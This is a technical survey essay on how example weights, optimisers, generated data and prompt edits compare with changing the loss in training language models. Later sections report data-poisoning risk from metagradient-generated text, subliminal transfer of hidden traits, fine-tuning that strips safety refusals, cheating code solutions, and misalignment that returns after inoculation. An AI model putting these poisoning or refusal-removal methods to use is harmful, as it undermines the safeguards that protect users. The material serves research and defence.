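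Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. The ratio of the class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. They did nine runs at each ratio, each lasting 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

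The differently weighted networks also agreed on individual images. For an average test image, 82% of them gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over the nine runs, which removes some random variation. The effect of the weights still faded with 5% of the training images deliberately mislabelled, because the network could memorise the wrong labels.

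Deleting examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weights did not correct this. Deletion can remove the points that determine the boundary, whereas a small positive weight leaves them in place. So when a network fits its training data perfectly, applying Elkan's rule by deleting examples can lead to a different classifier than applying it by reducing their weights.

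Later theory clarified when the effect of weights should fade. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that when the data are separable, the distance to the largest-margin solution shrinks at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so weights can matter for a long time. If the data are not separable, weights have a permanent effect. For example, if a dataset records answer B for 60% of the copies of a prompt and answer C for the rest, no model can give both answers probability 1, so the weights still determine which probabilities minimize the loss.

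Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training. For squared error and a linear model with more parameters than examples, every step moves the parameters along some combination of the training inputs. Only one point reachable in this way fits all the targets, so the weights affect the path training takes but not where it ends. They prove nearly the same for extremely wide networks, if the weights settle at positive values.

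They also show that a penalty on large parameters prevents fading only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

### Losses with a lasting effect

A designer can avoid fading by changing how the loss depends on the margin. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study the loss

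$$\omega \log\left(1 + e^{\iota - \Delta m}\right),$$

where each class has its own weight $\omega$, additive term $\iota$ and multiplier $\Delta$. For large margins, this is approximately $e^{-(\Delta m - \iota - \log \omega)}$. The weight and the additive term shift the margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as margins grow. The multiplier rescales the margin, so its effect remains. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, only the ratio of the two multipliers affects the limit.

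In the example with two points, let $\Delta$ be 1/3 for the positive class and 1 for the negative class. Training then makes the positive margin three times the negative one, so $w + b = 3(w - b)$, which gives $b = w/2$. The boundary stays at −0.5 however large $w$ becomes.

The multiplier has a drawback early in training. When all the scores are still zero, it acts like an ordinary weight, so the positive class initially gets a third of the influence it should have. An additive term can offset this, so Kini and colleagues combine the two. They tested the losses on images in ten classes, the largest with 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The results are accuracies on a balanced test set:

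| Loss | Class sizes decrease gradually | Half the classes are small |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Log loss with class weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Multipliers only | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Additive terms only | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Both | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The theory doesn't predict that additive terms alone would beat multipliers alone. One likely reason for this result is that training was too short. In a related run with multipliers, the network classified only about 93% of its training images correctly after 200 passes, so it had not reached the stage the theorem describes. In a 300-pass test with photographs of birds, the order matched the theory. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 68.1% with log loss, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both.

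Wang, Chatterji and colleagues keep the weights but replace the rapidly shrinking tail of log loss with one that falls as $1/m^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 10 on the positive example makes its margin $\sqrt[3]{10} \approx 2.15$ times the negative one, and the boundary settles at −0.37 instead of drifting back to 0. Because of the cube root, a rare class may need a weight much larger than the class imbalance. In the setting they analyse, the best weight is about the cube of the imbalance, or 1,000 when one class is ten times as common as the other.

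One study kept training networks well after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training data, using ten cats for every dog in one test and an unbalanced set of photographs of people's hair in another. Weights had little effect with log loss, but networks trained with weights and a slowly decaying loss were more accurate, by as much as 9%. When training was stopped early, weights helped with both losses.

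Fujimoto and colleagues' conversion shows why fixed weights can't reproduce the slowly decaying loss. To match its gradient, log loss would need a weight of about $e^m/m^2$ on each example, where $m$ is the margin. This weight is 6 at a margin of 5 and 1.2 million at a margin of 20. Model-dependent weights can therefore reproduce this loss, but only if they grow without limit.

### How Adam changes the effect of a weight

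Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, $\bar g$, and one of their squares, $\overline{g^2}$. The step is

$$\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every example's weight by 10 multiplies both $\bar g$ and the square root by 10, so the factor cancels. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, analyse what happens as the gradients shrink. Once they are small compared with $\epsilon$, the step becomes proportional to the gradient, and a common factor matters again.

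Changing the weight of only some examples has a less obvious effect. Return to the parameter that only the rare group affects, with one example per step and running averages near their long-run values:

| Treatment of the rare group | Average gradient | Average squared gradient | Average Adam step, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of draws, weight 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1% of draws, weight 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
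| 10% of draws, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Plain gradient descent would move the parameter ten times as fast in the second and third rows as in the first. With Adam, the weight of 10 cancels, and drawing the group ten times as often makes the step only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large.

Relative weights still matter when groups push a parameter in opposite directions. Suppose the other examples each have a gradient of −0.02 on it. With equal weights, they outweigh the rare group, and the average gradient is −0.01. Giving the rare group a weight of 10 changes the average to 0.08, so training moves the parameter the other way. Drawing the group ten times as often gives the same average gradient, to two decimal places, but a step about three times as large as weighting does.

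Batch size also matters. If every step used the whole dataset, the gradient in the table would be constant, and Adam would move the parameter by $\eta$ in all three rows. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, prove that batching can change which classifier Adam approaches. On some constructed datasets, Adam with one example per step approaches the same largest-margin solution as gradient descent. With the whole dataset in each step, it approaches a solution that maximizes the margin under a different measure of distance.

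Adam's rescaling may have contributed to the diverging runs of Zhu, Xia and colleagues, and it can also make carefully chosen weights counterproductive. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) computes weights for fine-tuning examples from their gradients. When it used the raw gradients, the model did worse than when examples were selected but not weighted. The weights became useful once the method accounted for the optimiser's rescaling.

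### Do weights fade in language-model fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a language model usually involves far fewer passes through the data than the experiments in which the weights' effect faded. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that this matters. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect, whereas developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

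Recent experiments confirm that weights can affect fine-tuning. For example, Wu and colleagues' token weights changed mathematics scores by many points. *PriFT* compared sources of token weights by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Under every weighting rule tested, token weights from the original pretrained model gave better results than those from the model in training. Token weights from partly fine-tuned copies were less useful the longer the copies had trained. This problem is separate from fading, which concerns the weights' influence rather than their quality.

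In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), drawing selected examples more often also improved models fine-tuned on mathematics with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The gains extended to tests on kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

None of these experiments trained the same language model for many passes under different weights, so they don't show how quickly the effect would fade. It seems most likely to fade when a developer repeats a small dataset many times without strong regularisation.

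Weights can also have little effect for reasons unrelated to fading. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mathematically estimated how much each example affects whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then selected the top 2.5%. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects throughout training, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights showed no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the same examples produced large changes in the intended direction.

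The contrast was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling or deleting the selected examples left the score between 0.816 and 0.863, while rewriting their answers to discourage refusal brought it as low as 0.416. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data only slightly increases the emphasis on answers already in the training data, whereas rewriting can replace them with their opposites.

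## How far can generated training data stand in for a loss?

Luo and colleagues rewrote only the answers in existing examples. A designer can instead write the whole dataset, including the prompts, by searching for texts that produce a chosen result under ordinary training.

### Writing data for a known learner

This search is known as machine teaching, and *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (2024) traces it to a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. The teacher already knows the target model and looks for a small training set from which a given learning algorithm will produce it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. The classifier needs about 1,000 randomly chosen labelled points to locate the threshold to within 0.001, but a teacher needs only two,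 one just below the threshold and one just above.

The right dataset depends on how the learner learns. Suppose the target is the line $y = 2x$ and the teacher may give one example, at $x = 1$. A learner that minimizes squared error needs the label 2. A learner with a ridge penalty chooses the slope $w$ that minimizes $(y - w)^2 + \lambda w^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, that slope is half the label, so the teacher has to supply 4. This false label cancels the effect of the penalty, but it would teach the first learner a slope of 4. Zhu, Singla and colleagues point out that a teacher who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't teach the slope exactly with any finite dataset.

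Dataset distillation, which Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced for images in 2018, applies the idea to neural networks by searching for a few synthetic examples that train a model about as well as a large real dataset does. Text is harder because a program can't adjust a word by a small amount as it can a pixel. In *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) look for readable texts whose average gradient points in the same direction as the real data's. Their method matches gradients only at the pretrained parameters, and relies on fine-tuning not moving the model far from them. Starting from 5 to 50 real examples of a classification task, they generated 100 synthetic ones, and training on these beat training on the real examples by up to 32.4%.

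### What is one training example worth?

For targets other than imitating real data, the search needs to know how the result of training would change if one example counted slightly more. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call derivatives of this kind metagradients. Let $\Phi$ be any differentiable measure of the trained model. After one step of log-loss training with weights $w_i$, from parameters $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the chain rule gives

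$$\frac{\partial \Phi(\theta_1)}{\partial w_i} = \eta\,\nabla\Phi(\theta_1)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

An example is valuable if a small training step on it raises $\Phi$. In the running example, let $\Phi$ be the mean reward, whose gradient at the start is (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). For a small step, the table of gradients gives a value of $-0.18\eta$ to a copy of A and $0.27\eta$ to a copy of either B or C. C has twice B's reward, but its probability is low, and a step on C raises that probability only about half as much as a step on B raises B's.

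The measure $\Phi$ doesn't have to concern answers. If it is the first parameter, A's score, the values are the first column of that table times $\eta$: $0.4\eta$, $-0.6\eta$ and $-0.6\eta$.

Over many steps, an early example also changes the gradients of all the later ones, so the program has to differentiate through the whole training run. Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a toy task. Engstrom and colleagues save a few states and recompute the rest. For 1,000 steps, they need on the order of 30 saved states and the computing time of about four training runs. They also had to make training smoother, because in standard setups the final model changed too abruptly with the weights, which often made the derivatives infinite or useless.

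In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use such derivatives to weight existing data. They trained a reward model on 155,577 human preferences, keeping the standard preference loss and choosing the weights to improve the model's predictions on science, mathematics and coding questions. Loss on unseen questions fell by 15% to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only selected examples. However, weighting can't add texts that are missing from the collection.

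### Training a generator

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use the derivatives to train a model that writes the data. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator, initially Llama 3.2 Instruct, rephrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on these texts with ordinary log loss, and every text has a weight of 1.
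3. The program computes the chosen metric on the trained target model.
4. It differentiates the metric with respect to each text's weight, without changing any weight. The derivative becomes that text's reward.
5. GRPO makes the generator more likely to write texts with above-average rewards.

The obvious alternative is to score each whole dataset by the metric. This gives only one reward per training run of the target model, and Thrush and colleagues estimate that it could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning.

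Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the gap between the update they compute and the ideal one, which is the gradient of the metric's expected value. The gap exists because changing the generator changes which texts the target model sees, whereas the derivative measures the effect of giving the same texts new weights. These are resampling and reweighting again, with the same expected gradient and different noise. The theorem says that the gap is at most of order

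$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T},$$

where the target model takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on batches of $B$ texts. The approximation is therefore good if the batches are large and the steps are small enough for their number. (The proof treats $T$ as the number of steps times their size, which would make the second term smaller than the printed statement does.)

The theorem assumes that the target model trains by plain stochastic gradient descent on a smooth, convex loss with bounded gradients, and that the metric and the generator's probabilities also change smoothly. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works for language models.

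### Pictures in the weights

One target was a QR code formed by changes to the output weight matrix of GPT-2, an early language model. The metric scored whether each weight in the matrix's upper left 21 by 21 corner rose or fell as the picture required. The generator trained for 200 rounds and wrote 98,304 texts in each. After 96 steps of ordinary training on the generator's texts, a map of which of the 441 weights had risen and which had fallen formed a scannable QR code. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once and did not test it separately on new articles.

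They did use new articles for a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in a 6 by 7 grid of weights. All 42 weights came out right only when the target model took 96 steps with Adam in every round of the generator's training, and only on the second attempt, though the first was close. The texts still read like ordinary, if clumsy, encyclopedia entries. With another metric, the generator learned to make the whole output matrix slightly smaller, but its texts degenerated into gibberish.

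These targets can't be written as labels, because neither the direction a weight moves nor the size of a matrix is an answer to a prompt. The invented examples for a ridge penalty isolate single weights. Texts for GPT-2 can't do this, but the generator can find a mixture of texts whose combined steps move many weights as required. The result matches the outcome of a training run of a certain length, which is a weaker match than having the same expected gradient or the same optimum.

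With two other metrics, the generator produced texts that people can interpret. One was the target model's loss on story passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learned to write in the language of the passages, even though the articles were in English and the prompt never mentioned translation. In the Spanish run, it picked up the style of the stories before it switched to Spanish. The other metric was the loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier, which the generator learned to write out.

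For the language targets, Thrush and colleagues also trained models on 10 million tokens of generated text, far more than the single step for which they had tuned the generator. These are perplexities on unseen Spanish passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better:

| Further training on | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 204 | 163 |
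| Texts from the untuned generator | 218 | 145 |
| Texts from a generator tuned with plain gradient descent | 54 | 34 |
| Texts from a generator tuned with Adam | 31 | 20 |
| Real Spanish passages | 18 | 14 |

"Plain gradient descent" and "Adam" are the optimisers used to train the target model inside each round. With plain gradient descent, the generator failed to draw the picture, switch language or produce the identifier, even after a search over learning rates, though the table shows that its texts still taught the model something useful about the Spanish passages. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the derivative is the product of gradients in the formula above, while Adam's derivative also includes the effect of its rescaling. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser that produced the successes. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for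 it.

### Where the metric goes

In all these experiments, the target model trained with unmodified log loss, but the generator's rewards still depended on the metric. The researchers had to write the metric as a differentiable function, evaluate it on a trained model in every round and differentiate back through the training. The QR code took nearly 20 million generated texts and 19,200 training steps on GPT-2. Someone who controlled the loss could have added the metric to it directly. The Spanish results show a similar drawback, since training on the real passages worked better than training on texts written to imitate their effect.

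Generating training data is useful to someone who can supply data but can't change the loss. That includes an attacker, and Thrush and colleagues warn that the method could produce subtle data poisoning. Once generated, the texts can be stored as an ordinary dataset with equal weights, and the metric appears nowhere in it.

### Data with a hidden effect

Data can also have an effect that nobody optimized it for and that nobody reading it would expect. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case, subliminal learning, in 2025. In the setup that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything else. A student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists with log loss. When asked for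 its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical account relies on the shared starting point, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters are $\theta_0 + \epsilon v$, a small change from the student's parameters $\theta_0$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. On any inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\epsilon J v$. A step on the squared difference moves the student by $\eta\epsilon J^\top J v$, and the component of this move along the teacher's own change is proportional to

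$$v^\top J^\top J v = \lVert J v \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So, to first order, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs never moves the student away from the teacher's change. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its $J$ is then different. Even with a shared start, the argument doesn't determine how much of a trait the student acquires, and a teacher that only received an instruction has no parameter change for the student to follow.

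The amount of transfer depends on how the student trains. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the same 25,800 number lists. A student that could change all its parameters named the cat 3% of the time. One that could change only the smallest low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact add-on to each weight matrix, named it 87% of the time. Penalties on large changes also strengthened the effect in larger adapters. With 500,000 different lists, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer even when all the parameters could change. Nief and colleagues had found no effect in that case, which was part of their reason for concluding that the effect was an artifact of LoRA.

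The effect of training on generated data can also depend on the prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student was trained with an opening line that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when that line was present, and in 0.9% with the model's default opening line.

The lists don't mention cats or wolves, but the signal in them is sometimes statistically simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with independent random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, but in the larger OLMo models they tested, only 5% to 36% did. Most of the signal for those OLMo models must therefore be in something else, such as the order of the numbers.

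### Does the data work on other learners?

Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
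| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The student and teacher therefore don't need to share a starting point, but training on number lists works far better when they do. Sharing one did not consistently help when the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students had written.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weak transfer. Instructing the teacher has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns to add the same vector. Adding this vector reliably lowers the loss on lists from the model it came from, but does so less reliably on lists from a different model.

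Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student built on the same model trained on those answers. In one setup, the student's letter-counting accuracy reached 59.8%, 32.5 points above the untrained model. A student from another model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9%.

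Generated data seem to transfer better between models when their effect comes from readable content. Nguyen and colleagues generated their texts with one model, Phi, and report that the texts also work for fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. Earlier distillation methods produced lists of numbers instead of words, and these lists are useless to a model that represents words differently. Driss and colleagues report that weights for training examples learned with a small model also help much larger ones.

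Thrush and colleagues tuned their Spanish texts for Llama 3.2 Instruct, and the table of perplexities shows that the texts also worked on Llama 3.2 Base. The two models are closely related, but Spanish stories would probably help any model trained on them. The researchers tested transfer only for the language targets, not for the pictures, and there is no obvious reason why texts that draw a 67 in GPT-2's weights would draw one in any other network.

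## Is the contrast between data and loss real or a choice of description?

If we could find a dataset to reproduce the effect of any loss on any network, the contrast between data and loss would be a matter of wording. The texts that draw a 67 in GPT-2's weights when it is trained on them probably don't show this is possible, because they suit one network and one way of training it. But some writers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a loss or a reward, like data, is only a way of choosing updates to the parameters.

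### Rewards as weights on updates

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes this argument about reinforcement learning. Turner prefers to treat a reward as a reinforcement schedule, a rule for which behaviours to strengthen, rather than, as is usual, a measure of how good an outcome is. Turner thinks a similar lesson applies to losses. A later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), adds that the reward roughly sets the learning rate for each recorded action.

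The policy gradient fits this description because the reward only multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$. But "learning rate" is a loose term for this multiplier. As Turner acknowledges, real programs use the advantage instead of the raw reward, so the multiplier can be negative. It can also differ between two answers with the same reward. In GRPO, for example, a right answer's weight depends on how many other answers in its group are right.

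Turner's main conclusion is that the trained model will not in general choose actions for the sake of reward. One argument is that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the same case more simply, arguing that the training program uses the reward to adjust the parameters between attempts and that the model never observes the reward.

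Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to the left, the agent still ran to the right.

In the training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, so a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would go to practically the same attempts. Replacing one reward with the other, or reweighting the attempts, would therefore have changed almost nothing. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere could have taught the agent the difference, and on those levels the choice of reward would have mattered.

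The replies to these essays mostly dispute how far the argument reaches. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had already limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. That excludes methods such as value iteration, which estimates the total future reward from every situation and then picks actions by those estimates. Turner's original essay grants that such methods provably find the best policy under certain conditions, but argues that no real agent meets those conditions, because an agent would have to try everything, including actions that would destroy it.

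A commenter on Ringer's essay objects that training won't necessarily select a model that earns high reward. If all the models near it in parameter space earn little reward, training has no path to it. So the outcome depends on the starting parameters as well as on the data and the reward.

Even if trained models don't pursue reward, the reward can still describe what the training procedure is doing. In the running example, we can predict that on-policy training ends at C just from knowing that it increases expected reward, whereas training with the same weights on frozen answers leads to a mixture of B and C. To predict where training ends from a schedule of reinforcement, we also need a rule for how the data change.

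### Tasks defined by examples

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a car detector and an airplane detector can use the same loss, so the difference in what they detect must come from the training data. They extend this idea to control by having the user supply examples of success, such as images of an open door, instead of writing a reward function.

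A classifier then learns to predict whether the task will eventually be solved. It trains with log loss on the success examples, labelled 1, and on other recorded steps with the soft label

$$\frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w},$$

where $w$ is the classifier's current odds of success at the next step and $\gamma$ discounts the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$, the label is 0.31. If the program keeps a separate estimate for every situation and action, the expected updates are the same as those of value iteration, with a reward proportional to the probability that a situation solves the task.

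That reward depends on an assumption about how often the user visited each situation, as well as on the examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a situation solves the task is proportional to its share of the success examples divided by its share of the user's visits. Suppose 80% of the examples of a tidy room show objects on a high shelf and 20% on a low one. If the user visited the shelves in those proportions, the two shelves are equally good. But the basic method assumes that the user visited each shelf as often as the robot did. If the robot was at the high shelf 20% of the time and at the low one 80%, the high shelf comes out 16 times as good. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov also analyse a worst-case version that avoids the assumption.

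Under the argument about detectors, the loss also matters. For the same targets, the mean minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta take a middle position in describing reinforcement learning as supervised learning on optimized data. They write that turning good data into a good policy is easy, and that the hard part is getting the data. Other conversions suggest this holds more generally. Recomputing soft labels still requires the program to evaluate the loss they imitate, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning still requires a grader, and Thrush and colleagues' generator still requires the metric.

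Other researchers stress what a conversion can lose. Song, Swamy and colleagues proved a coverage theorem that gives DPO a weaker guarantee than RLHF, and Swamy and colleagues found in experiments that online training did better than offline training on the same human judgements. These findings are compatible with the algebra, because a conversion that is exact under its assumptions can fail when a training run violates them.

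### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a change of wording from a change of method:

1. Can the designer write the substitute before training starts?
2. Does it need the model's own probabilities?
3. Does it work for another learner?
4. Does it produce the same model in practice?

| Conversion | Written in advance? | Needs the model's probabilities? | Works for another learner? | Same model in practice? |
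|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error costs to example weights | Yes | No | Yes | Often, but noise and the optimiser can cause differences |
| Policy gradient to reward-weighted regression | One round at a time | No, only its answers | Yes, but it may lower the reward | Unclear |
| RLHF to DPO | The pairs, but not their moving weights | Yes, and the reference model's | The pairs do, with new reference probabilities | Often not |
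| Negative examples to positive soft labels | Only if the labels are frozen | Yes | No | Not if the labels are frozen |

The contrast between data and loss comes closest to being purely a choice of description when the weights reflect unequal error costs. A hospital can calculate these weights from the costs of its errors without looking at the model.

In the first round of the running example, training on the dataset for reward-weighted regression raises mean reward from 0.5 to 1.4 for the model that produced the answers. If a model that already answered C 90% of the time and B otherwise were trained on the same dataset, its mean reward would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

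Soft labels for a negative example depend even more on their source. When the starting model has to avoid A, its own probabilities give labels of 75% B and 25% C. A second model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 would produce labels of 25% B and 75% C. Training the second model on the first model's labels would therefore teach it to prefer B to C as well as to avoid A.

A conversion can do well on the first three tests and still fail the fourth. Prioritized sampling and its equivalent loss performed alike on simulated robots but not on Atari games. In three of the four conversions in the table, some of what replaces the loss comes from the model itself. A finished file of examples would therefore leave something out, so in those cases the contrast between data and loss is real.

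### Are data the stronger lever?

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting answers changed a model far more than reweighting them. A technique called inoculation prompting changes only the prompts, leaving both the answers and their weights as they were.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in capitalized Spanish. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the same answers and the same loss, but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. Tested without the instruction, the new model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

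Reweighting the original examples could not do this. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its recorded answer and $x'$ the question with the instruction added. A positive weight $w$ gives the loss $-w \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is lowest when the model answers $x$ in Spanish and in capital letters. The inoculated loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x')$, does not directly constrain how the model answers $x$, so its behavior without the instruction depends on how it generalizes.

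A single word shows why the generalization differs. Suppose the recorded answer begins with "HOLA". Without the instruction, the model's most likely first word is "Hello", so a training step raises the probability of "HOLA" mainly by lowering that of "Hello", which pushes the model toward both Spanish and capitals. With the instruction, the most likely first word is already "Hola", so the step mainly pushes the model toward capitals. The two steps point in different directions, so no positive weight can turn one into the other. Weighting each word separately doesn't help either, because "HOLA" is both Spanish and in capitals.

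The case is different when the traits occur in separate examples. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The model then reliably spoke French. Giving the Spanish answers a weight of zero in the loss should have the same effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on cheating solutions to coding problems, which passed only the test shown in the prompt, while instructing it to write code that fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model later wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

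They also offer a rough formula for the effect. Let $T^*$ be the strength of a trait in the training answers, and $T_s$ its strength in the untrained model's answers when the instruction is present. Training with the instruction then changes the trait in ordinary use by

$$k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ measures how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose brevity has a strength of 90 in the training answers, and the untrained model scores 20 normally and 80 when told to be brief. With $k = 1$, ordinary training raises its brevity by 70 points, and inoculated training by only 10. In 32 comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found values of $k$ mostly close to 1. The formula also explains a failure. Inoculating against playfulness prevented a model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

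### The suppressed trait can return

The training data place no direct condition on ordinary prompts, so a suppressed trait can still appear in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that normally cause broad misbehaviour, such as insecure code. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so the source of the answers mattered even though the loss was the same.

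Diluting bad data with good data had a similar weakness. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

Later work has begun to describe what brings the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state predicts the trait's return better than the prompt's wording does. The trait tended to return more strongly when a prompt put the model in a state closer to the one it was in during inoculated training. This is a correlation, measured on two behaviours in two sizes of one model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instructions contained an invented token. Putting that token in a test prompt raised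 measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated the instruction often had a similar effect.

Relabelling can repair some of this. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced up to half of the answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and this weakened the unwanted trait under that instruction in every setup.

### A loss that rewrites its inputs

Inoculation shows that editing prompts can do more than weighting examples, but it doesn't show that data can do more than a loss. A designer could leave the dataset alone and define a new loss that inserts the instruction $s$ before it computes the model's probabilities:

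$$\ell(x, y) = -\log \pi(y \mid s, x).$$

This loss on the original data equals log loss on the edited data at every parameter setting, so training takes the same steps either way. The same is true when a program swaps an image classifier's labels inside the loss rather than in the dataset.

Researchers describe such edits in both ways. Tan and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method leaves the training objective unchanged. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method as a modification to reinforcement learning. The method has the model answer prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains it as if it had given those answers to prompts that permit misbehaviour. Swapping the prompts also makes training off-policy, so adding a constant to every reward moves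 the model's behaviour under the permissive prompt towards its behaviour under the strict one.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the alternative to editing data. They first train a low-rank adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, keep it attached while a second adapter learns from the unmodified task data, and remove it afterward. The second adapter is trained with ordinary log loss on the original prompts and answers, but the frozen adapter changes how that loss depends on the trainable parameters.

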